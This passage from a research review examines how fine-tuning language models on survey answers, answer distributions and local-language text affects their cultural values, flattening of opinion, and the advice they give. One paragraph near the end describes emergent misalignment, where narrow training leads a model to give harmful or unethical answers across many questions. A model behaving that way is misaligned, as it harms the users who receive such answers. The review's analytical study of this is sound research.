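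A random sample of 150 people is enough for a rough picture of a country. If half of them support something, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. This margin is the same in China as in Singapore, because it depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size. For a subgroup of 30 people, such as one of five Chinese regions, the margin is about 18 points. The full sample can show that most people expect a son to house his mother, but the regional subgroups are too small to show reliably whether people in the north-west feel differently from those in the south-east.

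The participants were not a random sample, though. They signed up through annotation companies and had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excludes many older and rural people. Yao and colleagues say they aimed to cover different groups but don't claim to match the population exactly. CARE has a far narrower base, since two people provided most of the ratings for the whole Arab world. Bagheri Nezhad cites a survey of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that they generally focus on majority populations and national categories and include little about minorities.

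Coverage is even thinner for any particular situation. Re3Culture's roughly 6,000 answers span four cultures and 145 subtopics, which is about ten answers per subtopic in each culture. Family questions have more because they were among the most popular, but participants chose their own questions, so few will have answered the same one. Ten answers can give a model examples of how Koreans reason about an ageing parent, but they can't show what share of Koreans would choose each option.

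The World Values Survey is much stronger on that point, averaging about 1,500 respondents per country. A project in Egypt could use it to estimate how opinion divides on duty to parents, then pay a smaller group to explain how they would weigh that duty in cases like the son's.

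## Higher agreement scores and the loss of differences between people

A survey can show how Egyptians differ in their views on duty to parents, but a model trained on that survey may give the same answer for everyone. Flattening is the loss of differences between groups or individuals in a model's answers after training. It can happen even while the model's agreement with real respondents rises.

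Training can erase disagreement within countries, differences between them, or both. A model that gave the same 60–40 split of answers for Egypt and Sweden would still show disagreement within each country, but no difference between them.

### More agreement, less variety

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. They used the answers of 20 respondents per country to 31 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and politics. With three wordings of each question, this came to 24,324 training examples. A second version of the training set left out the Americans and Australians. The researchers then asked each model to answer as 80 other respondents from each country.

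Every model's answers moved closer to those of the people it was imitating. On a scale of 0 to 100, average soft accuracy rose by between 1.7 points (Gemma 2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). But the models' answers for different cultures became much more alike. The table shows the models' diversity scores, compared with 37.9 for people.

| Model | Before training | Trained on 14 countries | Trained without the US and Australia |
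|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The researchers take scores this low to mean that two personas from different cultures have a more than 90 percent chance of giving identical answers. That overstates the result, because the score gives small differences only partial weight. On a four-point scale, a pair of neighbouring answers adds 0.33, so a score of 10 could mean that 30 percent of the pairs differed.

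The human score is also an unfair target, because Zhang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, so each persona got only the model's most likely answer. Suppose opinion in both Jordan and Bolivia splits 50–30–20 over the same three unordered options, and a model has learned this split perfectly. At zero temperature it gives the most common answer for every Jordanian and every Bolivian, so its diversity score is 0. Real people from the two countries would score 62, because two people picked at random disagree 62 percent of the time. The human score therefore includes a lot of ordinary disagreement that has nothing to do with culture.

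Comparing each model with itself before training is fairer, because the researchers tested both versions in the same way. In this comparison the scores fell by 11 to 28 points, which is still a large drop. Training removed most of the earlier variety, some of which was probably stereotype or noise.

### The commonest answer and the middle answer

One of the two forms of flattening was a shift toward the most common answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked how often people attend religious services, human respondents used all seven options, and 39 percent chose the most popular one. The trained models gave that answer far more often. An exception was Qwen3 trained without the American and Australian data, which most often gave an answer that only 6 percent of people had chosen.

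The other form was a shift towards the middle of the scale. On trust in people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of the human respondents chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "Do not trust very much" every time.

People gave an average of 3.6 different answers per question, while the models gave 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards. The models' answers matched the most common human answer about 40 percent of the time before training and 46 to 58 percent afterwards. Copying the majority can't fully explain these changes. After training on all 14 countries, Qwen2.5 gave an average of just 1.06 different answers per question, so it answered almost identically for everyone, but its answer was the most common human one in only 55.6 percent of cases.

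Zhang and colleagues also warn that flattening harms minorities, citing the Nigerian group that each model matched worst. Qwen2.5's agreement with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But three of the six models matched the group better after training on all 14 countries, and all six matched it worse only when the training set excluded the Americans and Australians. The warning is plausible, but mixed results for one hand-picked group don't establish it.

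### Why giving one answer scores so well

Suppose researchers ask Egyptians who should look after a widowed mother. Half say her son, 30 percent say her daughter, and 20 percent say a paid carer. The options have no order, so only exact matches count. A model that always answers "her son" scores 0.50 on average. If it gives the three answers in the same proportions as Egyptians do, it scores

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

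The same thing happens with any split of opinion, because a model that varies its answers at random scores a weighted average of the three shares, which can't be higher than the largest share.

When the options are ordered, the best single answer is the median, the answer of the person in the middle if everybody lines up from lowest to highest. Suppose people rate care homes on a five-point scale, with 40 percent choosing each end and 20 percent choosing the middle.

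| The model's answers | Average soft accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0.60 |
| Always 2, or always 4 | 0.55 |
| Same distribution as the people | 0.52 |
| Always 1, or always 5 | 0.50 |

The highest score goes to an answer that 80 percent of people did not give.

There is some sign of this effect even before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested only six models, but those with the least varied answers had the highest agreement (a correlation of −0.91). A developer who tries several training runs and keeps the one with the best agreement score will therefore tend to keep a model whose answers vary little.

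The arithmetic explains why flattening can be mistaken for progress, but not why training causes it, since fine-tuning does not use the agreement score. If the training set contains many people's separate answers to a question, the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of people who gave each answer. A model could learn the 50–30–20 split this way, but at zero temperature it would always pick the most common answer, which would hide the split. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with random sampling, which would have shown how much of the flattening came from the temperature setting.

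The arithmetic doesn't explain the models' answers to the question about trust. The models chose "Do not trust very much", but more than half of the respondents chose "Trust somewhat". That makes "Trust somewhat" both the most common answer and the median, so always giving it would have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models chose their answer because it lies close to most people's, but the training set may be the cause instead. The researchers deliberately selected varied responses for it, so its proportions of each answer may have differed from the public's.

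### Evidence from inside the models

Zhang and colleagues propose that the deeper cause is neural networks' tendency to find simple, low-rank solutions, which use few independent directions of variation. In their explanation, fine-tuning compresses what the model knows about many cultures into a small space, where the strongest patterns displace the weaker ones.

To look for this, they examined the models' neurons, the small units inside each layer that respond to particular features of the text. For every question they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer, then pooled the results across all questions. In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons on a model's original list were still on it after training. The number of new neurons was also relatively small, less than half the size of the original list for most models and about a quarter for Qwen2.5.

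This is weak evidence for the proposed cause. A count of active neurons is a rough proxy for rank, and causation may run the other way, since giving everyone the same answer requires less varied activity. The change was also about the same whether or not the training data included Americans and Australians. Any training on short multiple-choice answers might have produced it, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on questions unrelated to culture. They describe the analysis as an interpretation rather than a causal test. A causal test could restore the original activity in a trained model and check whether its answers became varied again.

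### Fixing one group at another's expense

A model's answers can also move in the same direction for everyone, which helps some groups and harms others. Czolgowski and Iyasele found this with their 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States. Their only test question was how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. 52 percent of Chinese respondents answered 1, and 39 percent of Americans answered 10.

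The study began with three untrained models, each from a different country. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from each country's personas (lower is better).

| Model and home country | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

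No model's answers were closest to those of people in its home country, and Qwen3's answers were further from Chinese people's than any other model's were from those of any group. Qwen3 tended to answer 7 or 8 even when answering as a Chinese person. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that human raters favoured respectful answers about God when Alibaba trained the model as an assistant, but they did not test a version without that training.

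The finding of no home advantage is weaker than it looks. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which did not take part in this wave of the survey, so nobody compared Bielik with Poles. The reported results for Gemma3 also conflict. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that it answered 7 for nearly every persona in every country. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that always answers 7 must be at least (7 − 2.8) / 9 = 0.47 from the Chinese distribution, more than twice the figure in the table. If the description is right and the figure is wrong, Gemma3 was closest to its home country after all.

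Next, Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five personas each model matched worst and trained a LoRA adapter on those groups' answers to other survey questions, none of them about religion. The desired answer to each question was the group's most common one. Bielik's five personas were all American and supplied 1,180 training pairs, while Qwen3's were all Chinese and supplied 1,003. They couldn't train Gemma3 because the software they used to run it gave no access to its weights.

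Bielik moved closer to all five American groups, and its distance from them fell by an average of 16.8 percent. The effect on the other 58 personas was small and not statistically significant when averaged together. But the average concealed large changes in opposite directions:

| Personas outside the training set | Average change in Bielik's distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (23) | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
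| Slovakia (23) | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| United States (12) | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |

The adapter had pushed Bielik's answers upwards for everyone, which brought them closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks but not to those of secular Chinese people. The five groups whose answers Bielik matched worst were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards. Four of these Chinese groups were aged 65 or over, and the fifth was women aged 50 to 64. For the least educated elderly Chinese men, the distance between Bielik's answers and their own rose from about 0.13 to 0.44, more than for any of the five American groups before training.

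Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret the gain as cultural learning, because Bielik improved on a question about religion after training on other subjects. The results for the 12 other American groups make this doubtful. If Bielik had learned something about American values, it should have improved for most of them too, but it got worse for half. A simpler explanation is that Bielik had been answering 5 too often. It gave that answer 90 percent of the time for one American group, so almost any shift toward higher answers would have helped. Even after training, Bielik's average distance from its five American groups was 0.284, hardly better than what Gemma3 achieved across all the American personas by nearly always answering 7.

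Qwen3's results support the simpler explanation. Training on Chinese answers moved the model further from four of its five Chinese groups and left the fifth almost unchanged. The average distance rose 13.9 percent, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The model also fit 16 of the 18 other Chinese groups worse and 15 of the 17 American groups better. For the Chinese group it fit worst, its answers moved up the scale, away from the secular answers it was supposed to learn. The adapter trained on American answers and the one trained on Chinese answers both made their models sound more religious.

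Size may explain the different outcomes for Bielik and Qwen3, since Bielik has 11 billion weights and Qwen3 has 4 billion. Czolgowski and Iyasele point to other studies in which larger models adapted better. But the two models also differ in their earlier training, the amount of new data and how far off they were at the start. One training run per model is not enough to separate these causes. Training both models on the same groups would help, as would comparing Qwen3-4B with a larger Qwen3.

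### Training on the whole distribution

The obvious remedy for training sets that leave out disagreement is to use the full distribution of answers as the target. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole countries. In one example, the model is asked how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. The target is the actual split among Andorrans, with 15 percent very interested, 29 percent somewhat, 28 percent not very and 28 percent not at all.

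Before a model writes its first word, it calculates a number z for each possible next word. The researchers take the numbers for the option letters A, B, C and so on, and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

m(k) = e^z(k) / ( e^z(1) + … + e^z(K) )

Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the people's shares, h, and the model's probabilities, m:

loss = h(1) × log( h(1) / m(1) ) + … + h(K) × log( h(K) / m(K) )

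The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for a real minority's answer approaches zero. The table shows this loss for the Egyptian example, where opinion splits 50–30–20, alongside the loss when the target is only the most common answer.

| The model's probabilities | Average score for exact matches | Loss, commonest answer as target | Loss, whole distribution as target |
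|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 percent | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90, 5 and 5 percent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 100, 0 and 0 percent | 0.50 | 0 | Infinite |

Cao and colleagues trained seven open models with LoRA on 6,841 answer distributions, covering 150 questions and 46 countries. Each distribution summarizes many people's answers, so this small dataset holds far more information about opinion than 6,841 individual answers would. They held out 61 questions about politics, a group of middle-income countries, and eight African countries, including Egypt.

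Training helped in every case. The table gives the Wasserstein distances for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, along with those for a control in which the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with another picked at random.

| Test | Untrained | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, African countries | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Training questions, medium-income countries | 0.145 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
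| New questions, training countries | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| New questions, medium-income countries | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

The distances fell by more than a third even for new questions in new countries, but most of the improvement did not depend on which country the prompt named. When the prompt named the wrong country, 78 percent of the improvement remained on the training questions and 93 to 96 percent remained on new questions. In all seven models, naming the right country reduced the distance on new questions by no more than 0.007.

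Cao and colleagues interpret this control more positively, concluding that training made the models more sensitive to the country in the prompt. They report that similarity drops by an average of 16.7 percent when the name is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the drop is between 2 and 5 percent for each model. The models did become somewhat more sensitive, and because many countries answer alike, a wrong name would lower even a perfect model's similarity by only a limited amount. Still, the models seem to have learned mostly how people in general spread their answers over a set of options.

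After training, the models' answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do. Training slightly increased this variation in the base version of Llama 3 and reduced it in the chat version. Training on distributions can therefore restore disagreement within a country while leaving the answers for different countries too similar. The models were also noticeably less accurate at picking the most common answer to new questions for Egypt and Tunisia than for most of the other African countries.

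### Groups within one country

The case for this method is stronger for groups within the United States. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built from American opinion polls. Its training set has 3,229 questions and the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Muslims and people with incomes under $30,000, for a total of about 70,000 answer distributions. The researchers used the same loss as Cao and colleagues.

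The researchers tested four models on about 500 questions from other polls by the same organization, some on subjects missing from the training data, such as guns. They also used 133 questions from a different organization's survey. Training reduced the Wasserstein distance by 32 to 42 percent compared with the best prompt for each model, based on the distances in the paper's main results, although the researchers put the top of the range at 46 percent. Llama 3 70B went from 0.138 to 0.094 on the first set of questions. Random guessing would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same people would score about 0.031.

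Suh and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers depended on the group named in the prompt. People's answers tend to differ more the further apart their levels of education are. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although only two of them were in its fine-tuning data. The original model did not reproduce it. So fine-tuning had taught the model something about differences between groups, as well as how Americans answer polls in general.

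They then trained the same model with different targets. Training on the whole distribution of answers gave the best results, and training on only the most common answer gave the worst. Copying each answer into the training set in proportion to its popularity gave results in between and required 50 or 100 times as many examples.

Training on a quarter of the data, roughly 17,500 distributions, produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data as they had would lower Mistral 7B's distance only from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice the distance between two samples of people. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their data, but no country has anything close to that many survey questions about its own values.

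Both methods also need a fixed list of options and a known share of people who choose each one. Cao and colleagues caution that their models can only predict survey answers. Learning the 50–30–20 split perfectly does not determine what advice a chatbot should give an Egyptian who asks what to do about his mother.

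## Whether trained answers carry over to advice and conduct

A model that has learned to answer surveys as Egyptians do may still give an Egyptian man the same advice about his mother as it did before training. Training can also affect how a model answers new survey questions, performs practical tasks such as moderating comments, or responds in open conversation. Most studies test survey questions or practical tasks, where answers are easier to score.

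### New survey questions

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* describes training models on 15 World Values Survey questions and testing them on six others. The training set had 100,000 answers from people in twelve countries but covered a narrow range of subjects. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook in about 60 words. After training, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 38.4 to about 53 percent for Qwen3.5 9B and from 49.7 to 57.9 percent for Tulu 3 70B, an open assistant based on Llama 3.1.

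A rule that always gives each question's most common answer, regardless of country or respondent, would score 52.6 percent. Qwen's 14-point gain only brought it level with that rule. Tulu did better, but two of the six test questions had also helped determine the descriptions of respondents' outlooks, so the prompts revealed part of the answer.

Tulu's answers also had only half the spread of people's answers, and sampling at the ordinary temperature of 1 restored almost none of the missing spread. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale.

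Training carries over to new survey questions, but Cao and colleagues' test with wrong country names also suggests that most of what carries over is general patterns in how people answer surveys.

A harder test holds out whole values as well as individual questions, so a model can't do well on the new values just by reusing its trained answer to a similar question. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) does this with a 21-item values questionnaire from the European Social Survey. Models train on nine items covering four values and are tested on twelve items covering six others. Separate tests use new countries, or new values and new countries together.

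### Moderating comments

Training on survey answers barely improved chat models' results on the offensiveness tests described earlier. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that general value data lacks the information such tasks require. For example, the "OK" hand sign is rude in Turkey, and a model can't work that out from survey answers about how important family is to Turks.

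Value training and task training can also conflict. The paper doesn't trace the cause, but in its Chinese results, training on survey answers probably disrupted the way Llama 3.1 8B handled a yes-or-no task. The model's score for detecting gender bias fell from 16.67 to 8.22 after this training, which could reflect a change in values. However, its score for detecting spam also fell, from 43.25 to 37.85, and a change in values is unlikely to explain that.

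The researchers' own method, CultureManager, creates training data in the format of the task:

1. GPT-4o reads some unlabelled examples of the task and writes web searches about the culture, such as how traditional Chinese values affect perceptions of gender.
2. A search program retrieves pages, and GPT-4o summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the task's format, about 1,000 per culture.
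4. The researchers train a separate LoRA adapter for each culture.
5. When a new text arrives, the model itself guesses which culture the text belongs to, and the software switches on the matching adapter.

The table gives average F1 scores for each culture on two moderation tasks. The reworded answers are in the style of CultureLLM, and the prompt is an instruction to the untrained model to answer as a member of the culture.

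| Culture | Untrained | Cultural prompt | Survey answers | Reworded survey answers | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30.97 | 56.34 | 42.95 | 49.73 | 57.18 |
| Bengali | 48.18 | 49.33 | 49.16 | 46.30 | 51.53 |
| Chinese | 29.96 | 27.63 | 23.04 | 31.78 | 49.57 |
| Spanish | 48.39 | 52.60 | 49.79 | 53.39 | 54.71 |
| Turkish | 44.14 | 57.42 | 52.61 | 58.52 | 61.69 |

The prompt did better than training on the original survey answers in all five cultures. CultureManager did better than the prompt, but 70 percent of its total lead came from its Chinese results. Its score on the Chinese gender-bias task was also unstable, with a standard deviation of about 15 points across five runs.

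Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried training on survey answers first and then on the synthetic task data. In four of the five cultures, this worked better than either alone. Broad value training may therefore be useful preparation, even when it does little by itself. But the combined model was also trained on more examples, and the researchers did not try starting with another country's survey answers, so the benefit could come from the extra training rather than from the culture's values.

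Survey training lowered the Arabic average of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 65.11 to 63.29, but raised the smaller model's by 12 points. This suggests that the Arabic survey answers mostly fixed a weakness in the small model. In Bengali, however, the larger model benefited more from survey training than the smaller one.

### Moral judgments and games

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested more directly whether a change in survey answers affects judgments about particular cases. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, then used several question templates to expand them into 16,000 training examples. To weaken a value such as security, they trained an adapter to give every security statement the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, and to rate all the other statements as the original model had. They also trained a control adapter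 on the same questions with the original model's ratings, so practice with the survey format can't explain a difference between the two adapters.

The training carried over to new statements. Ratings for the targeted value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings for the other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. Nie and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of the possible verdicts moved in the expected direction, on a scale where a complete reversal scores 200 points.

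The average shift was 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. This is equivalent to moving about 2.5, 5 and 9 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite. So the training did affect moral judgments, but it would not have changed the model's verdict on most posts.

The results varied widely between values and models. Weakening security shifted Qwen3 by 60.7 points and Falcon3 by only 10.6. Weakening conformity moved all three models slightly in the wrong direction, even though their survey ratings had fallen as intended. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. When they rewrote the statements to describe active choices, the shift became positive for all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements in the opposite way changed Qwen3's shift from +14.6 to −11.8. Training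 on the same value can therefore shift judgments in opposite directions, depending on how the examples express it.

A localization project may also need to strengthen a value rather than weaken it. When the researchers trained models to give the target value the highest rating, the average shift was only 0.6 to 3.6 points, partly because most ratings were already high. The main results omit tradition, which would matter a great deal in Egypt, because too few of the posts centered on it.

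Nie and colleagues also had the models play text adventures that reward players for reaching goals. Models trained to value achievement less scored lower than the control in all three cases. Training models to value power less had mixed effects, probably because the survey statements were about status and authority, while the game recorded manipulative or harmful conduct. Training seems to carry over best when the training examples and the new situation describe a value in similar terms.

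Yao and colleagues found only a weak link between people's questionnaire answers and their priorities in concrete situations, so a model whose advice perfectly reflected the survey answers it was trained on might still give the wrong advice.

### When a model's stances are set

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended replies at successive points in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked 550 questions on eleven topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five replies to each. GPT-4o classified every reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with 92 percent of GPT-4o's classifications.

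The researchers first fine-tuned four small base models on two widely used datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. Neither was designed to teach values, but both changed the models' stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral replies from Llama 3 3B by 38 percentage points, while Alpaca raised the share of supportive replies by 15. The training data had similar leanings. Among examples related to the test topics, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

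The WildChat shift was nearly complete after 9 percent of the training. The researchers first saved a copy of the model at roughly that point, after about 64,000 examples, so the experiment can't show whether a thousand examples would have been enough.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two standard datasets of about 61,000 pairs each, and they conclude that it changed the models' values very little. That fits the results on abortion, but one dataset raised support for climate action by 20 points with one algorithm and 27 with another. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

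The researchers suspected that standard preference data has little influence on values because the preferred and rejected replies usually differ in style rather than stance. To test this, they had a model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained on these pairs with three algorithms. When the supporting replies were preferred, DPO, the method used for CARE, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a related method that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version, raised it by 15. PPO, which uses a separate model to score replies, had no effect. When the opposing replies were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

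Bhatia and colleagues attribute these differences to the algorithms' formulas. But they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two. Some of DPO's advantage may come from the higher rate.

A localization project usually uses its small dataset to fine-tune a finished assistant that already has stances. The synthetic experiment suggests that fewer than 10,000 pairs can change those stances, as long as the two replies in each pair clearly disagree. For the Egyptian son, both replies should be equally fluent and well informed, but one should recommend that his mother move in and the other a care home. CARE's pairs probably provide a weaker signal about values, because their replies also differ in quality. A stance that the assistant rarely takes will also be harder to make dominant.

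### Broad shifts from narrow data

Narrow training can also have much wider effects than these results suggest. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two actions, one for each end of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained one copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, and kept all questions about work and family for testing.

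After supervised fine-tuning on a small part of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly every new question. The shift was about as strong for work and family as for the subjects in the training set. The models also increasingly argued for the trained side in free-form replies, as rated by a language model. This is the best evidence here that multiple-choice training could change the advice the Egyptian son receives, although the test used single replies rather than conversations.

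The shift was imprecise, however, because the models gradually lost their ability to take either side on request during training. By the end, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, even when the prompt told it to follow the opposite principle. An Egyptian woman who told such a model that her independence came first might still get advice based on family duty. The ability to argue for the other side in free-form replies lasted longer but also declined.

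Dierking and colleagues tested whether the model was refusing to take the other side or could no longer identify that side's answer. In most failures, it could not identify the answer. They then gave the trained Llama model brief further training on examples that only required matching answers to principles. The rates at which it identified the right answer and followed instructions to take the other side both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while its default stance mostly stayed the same. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, such a quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had hidden the model's understanding of the other side without erasing it.

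Real cultural data would rarely be this one-sided, because people within any country disagree. Training on a mixture of answers might do less damage. But a dataset that keeps only the most common answer to each question is close to the one used in this experiment.

Broad effects can also be unintended. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of examples makes a model give harmful or unethical answers to many, but not all, other questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after such training. The changes on training and test prompts overlapped considerably, which helps explain why the effect spreads. A model's internal activity on a test question before training also helped predict how it would answer that question afterwards.

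How far the effects of training on a narrow dataset spread depends partly on associations the model already has, which its developers did not choose and may not know about. If a model associates religious observance with obedience to parents, training it on Egyptians' answers about religion could change its advice on whether to move a parent into a care home. The new advice would reflect the model's idea of religious people, and might be quite different from what religious Egyptians would say.

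### Three explanations, and a test to separate them

The simplest explanation for a shift is that the model has learned a new answer format. This fits Qwen3.5's gain on new survey questions, which brought it only to the level of the most common answers. It also fits the Arabic moderation scores, which survey training improved for the small model but not the large one. WildChat's effect is similar, because the models probably copied a chatbot's neutral way of answering.

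Another possibility is that training draws out an existing persona, so that a stance the model could already take becomes its default. Dierking and colleagues' results fit this best, since their models could argue for either side before training. It could also plausibly explain Nie and colleagues' results. Their control rules out practice with the format as the explanation, and their training examples contained only ratings, so the models must have inferred what caring less about security implies for a loan to a friend.

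The third explanation is that the model has learned new values, so it makes judgments that no prompt could have produced before fine-tuning. None of these results requires this explanation, but few of the experiments could have detected such a change.

A swapped-answer test, built on the controls described earlier, could separate the three. Researchers would train one adapter on Egyptians' answers, another on Koreans' answers to the same questions, and a third on the original model's own answers. They would then ask all three for advice, in Arabic and without naming a country, about situations that do not appear in the training data. They would put the same requests to the untrained model with the best available prompt for Egypt, and ask a varied sample of Egyptians what they would advise. The closest match to the Egyptians' range of advice would show which explanation is right:

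| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Changed answer format | All three adapters improve by about the same amount |
| Existing persona drawn out | The Egyptian adapter beats the other two, but the prompted model does just as well |
| New values learned | The Egyptian adapter also beats the prompted model, especially where that model misjudges Egyptians |

The researchers should also test whether each adapter can still argue against its usual advice when instructed to, because one that can't would poorly serve Egyptians who disagree with the majority.

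## What language training adds, and what it leaves unchanged

Many localization projects train a model on text in the local language rather than on survey answers, and expect it to learn local values along with the language. This is plausible, because what Egyptians write in Arabic includes their opinions about mothers, sons and care homes. If this worked, a team in Cairo could skip the surveys and paid raters and collect a lot of Arabic text instead.

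But a language and a culture rarely cover the same people. Xu and colleagues tested CultureSPA only in English, partly because speakers of one language can hold very different values and people who share a culture may speak several languages. Web text has the same problem. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label web pages with any cultures they touch on and the place they are about. Among the Arabic pages with cultural content, 18.7 percent were about Egypt, 10.8 percent about Saudi Arabia and 5.7 percent about Morocco. Among the Portuguese pages with cultural content, 74.1 percent were about Brazil and 10.7 percent about Portugal. A model trained on Arabic web pages would learn about many countries that disagree with each other, and one trained on Portuguese pages would learn mostly about Brazil.

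### The usual recipe

A team that adapts an open model to a language usually takes some or all of three steps. The first is continued pretraining on local books, news and web pages, which normally takes far more text than a small fine-tuning dataset contains. The second is fine-tuning on instructions and answers, either written by local people or translated by software from an English collection. The third is preference training on ranked replies. The table shows what each kind of data could plausibly change in the Egyptian son's answer.

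| Training data | What it can most easily change | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local text | Fluency, facts and some awareness of norms | How the assistant weighs those norms in its advice |
| Translated instructions | Fluency and the habit of answering in Arabic | Anything absent from the English originals |
| Instructions written locally | All four layers, if the writers give their own judgments | Subjects and social groups the writers leave out |
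| Ranked replies | The value judgment, if the replies differ in values | Values, if the replies differ mainly in style or accuracy |

Continued pretraining makes Egyptian opinions easier for the model to reproduce, but an assistant's usual stance depends heavily on later training steps. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction datasets changed models' stances despite not being designed to teach values. A translated instruction dataset could do the same in Arabic. For example, an English prompt might ask how to tell a mother that it is time for assisted living, and the reply might recommend setting boundaries. Training on a translation of this example would teach the model good Arabic, but also the advice an American counsellor might give. An Egyptian writing an example from scratch might instead ask how three brothers should share the cost of a nurse.

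### Better language, same values?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' values. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The test had four steps:

1. For each survey topic with a clear "for" and "against", find the share of the population in favour.
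2. Ask the model, in the local language and without naming a country, to imagine surveying ten random people on the topic and give their answers.
3. Have GPT-3.5 label each imagined answer as for, against or neither, and calculate the share in favour.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the model's shares and the population's. It is 1 if the model puts the topics in the same order of popularity as people do, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

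The researchers then estimated how this correlation changed with a model's average score on language benchmarks, allowing for how consistently the model answered. Gemma models with better language scores matched people's opinions more closely in all four languages. The OpenAI models did not show this pattern. Their slopes were 0.11 for English, 0.09 for Portuguese, 0.01 for Danish and −0.19 for Dutch. Only the English and Dutch slopes were statistically significant, and the negative Dutch slope means that models with better language scores matched people's opinions less closely.

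Each of these slopes is fitted to only three models, which differ in much more than language skill. For example, GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5 in size, training data and preference training, any of which could have changed its values. The models are also old. The study is good evidence that values don't automatically improve with language ability, but it can't isolate the effect of language training.

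Consistency had a much larger coefficient (0.62) than language ability. Rystrøm and colleagues take this as a sign that noise is a major limit on cultural alignment, and part of the relationship follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model's answers on one run correlate at only 0.4 with its answers on another, while two samples of people correlate at 0.75. The correlation between the model and the people will then be at most about √(0.4 × 0.75) = 0.55, even if the model's underlying values match theirs exactly. Training that only makes a model's answers more consistent can therefore be mistaken for cultural learning.

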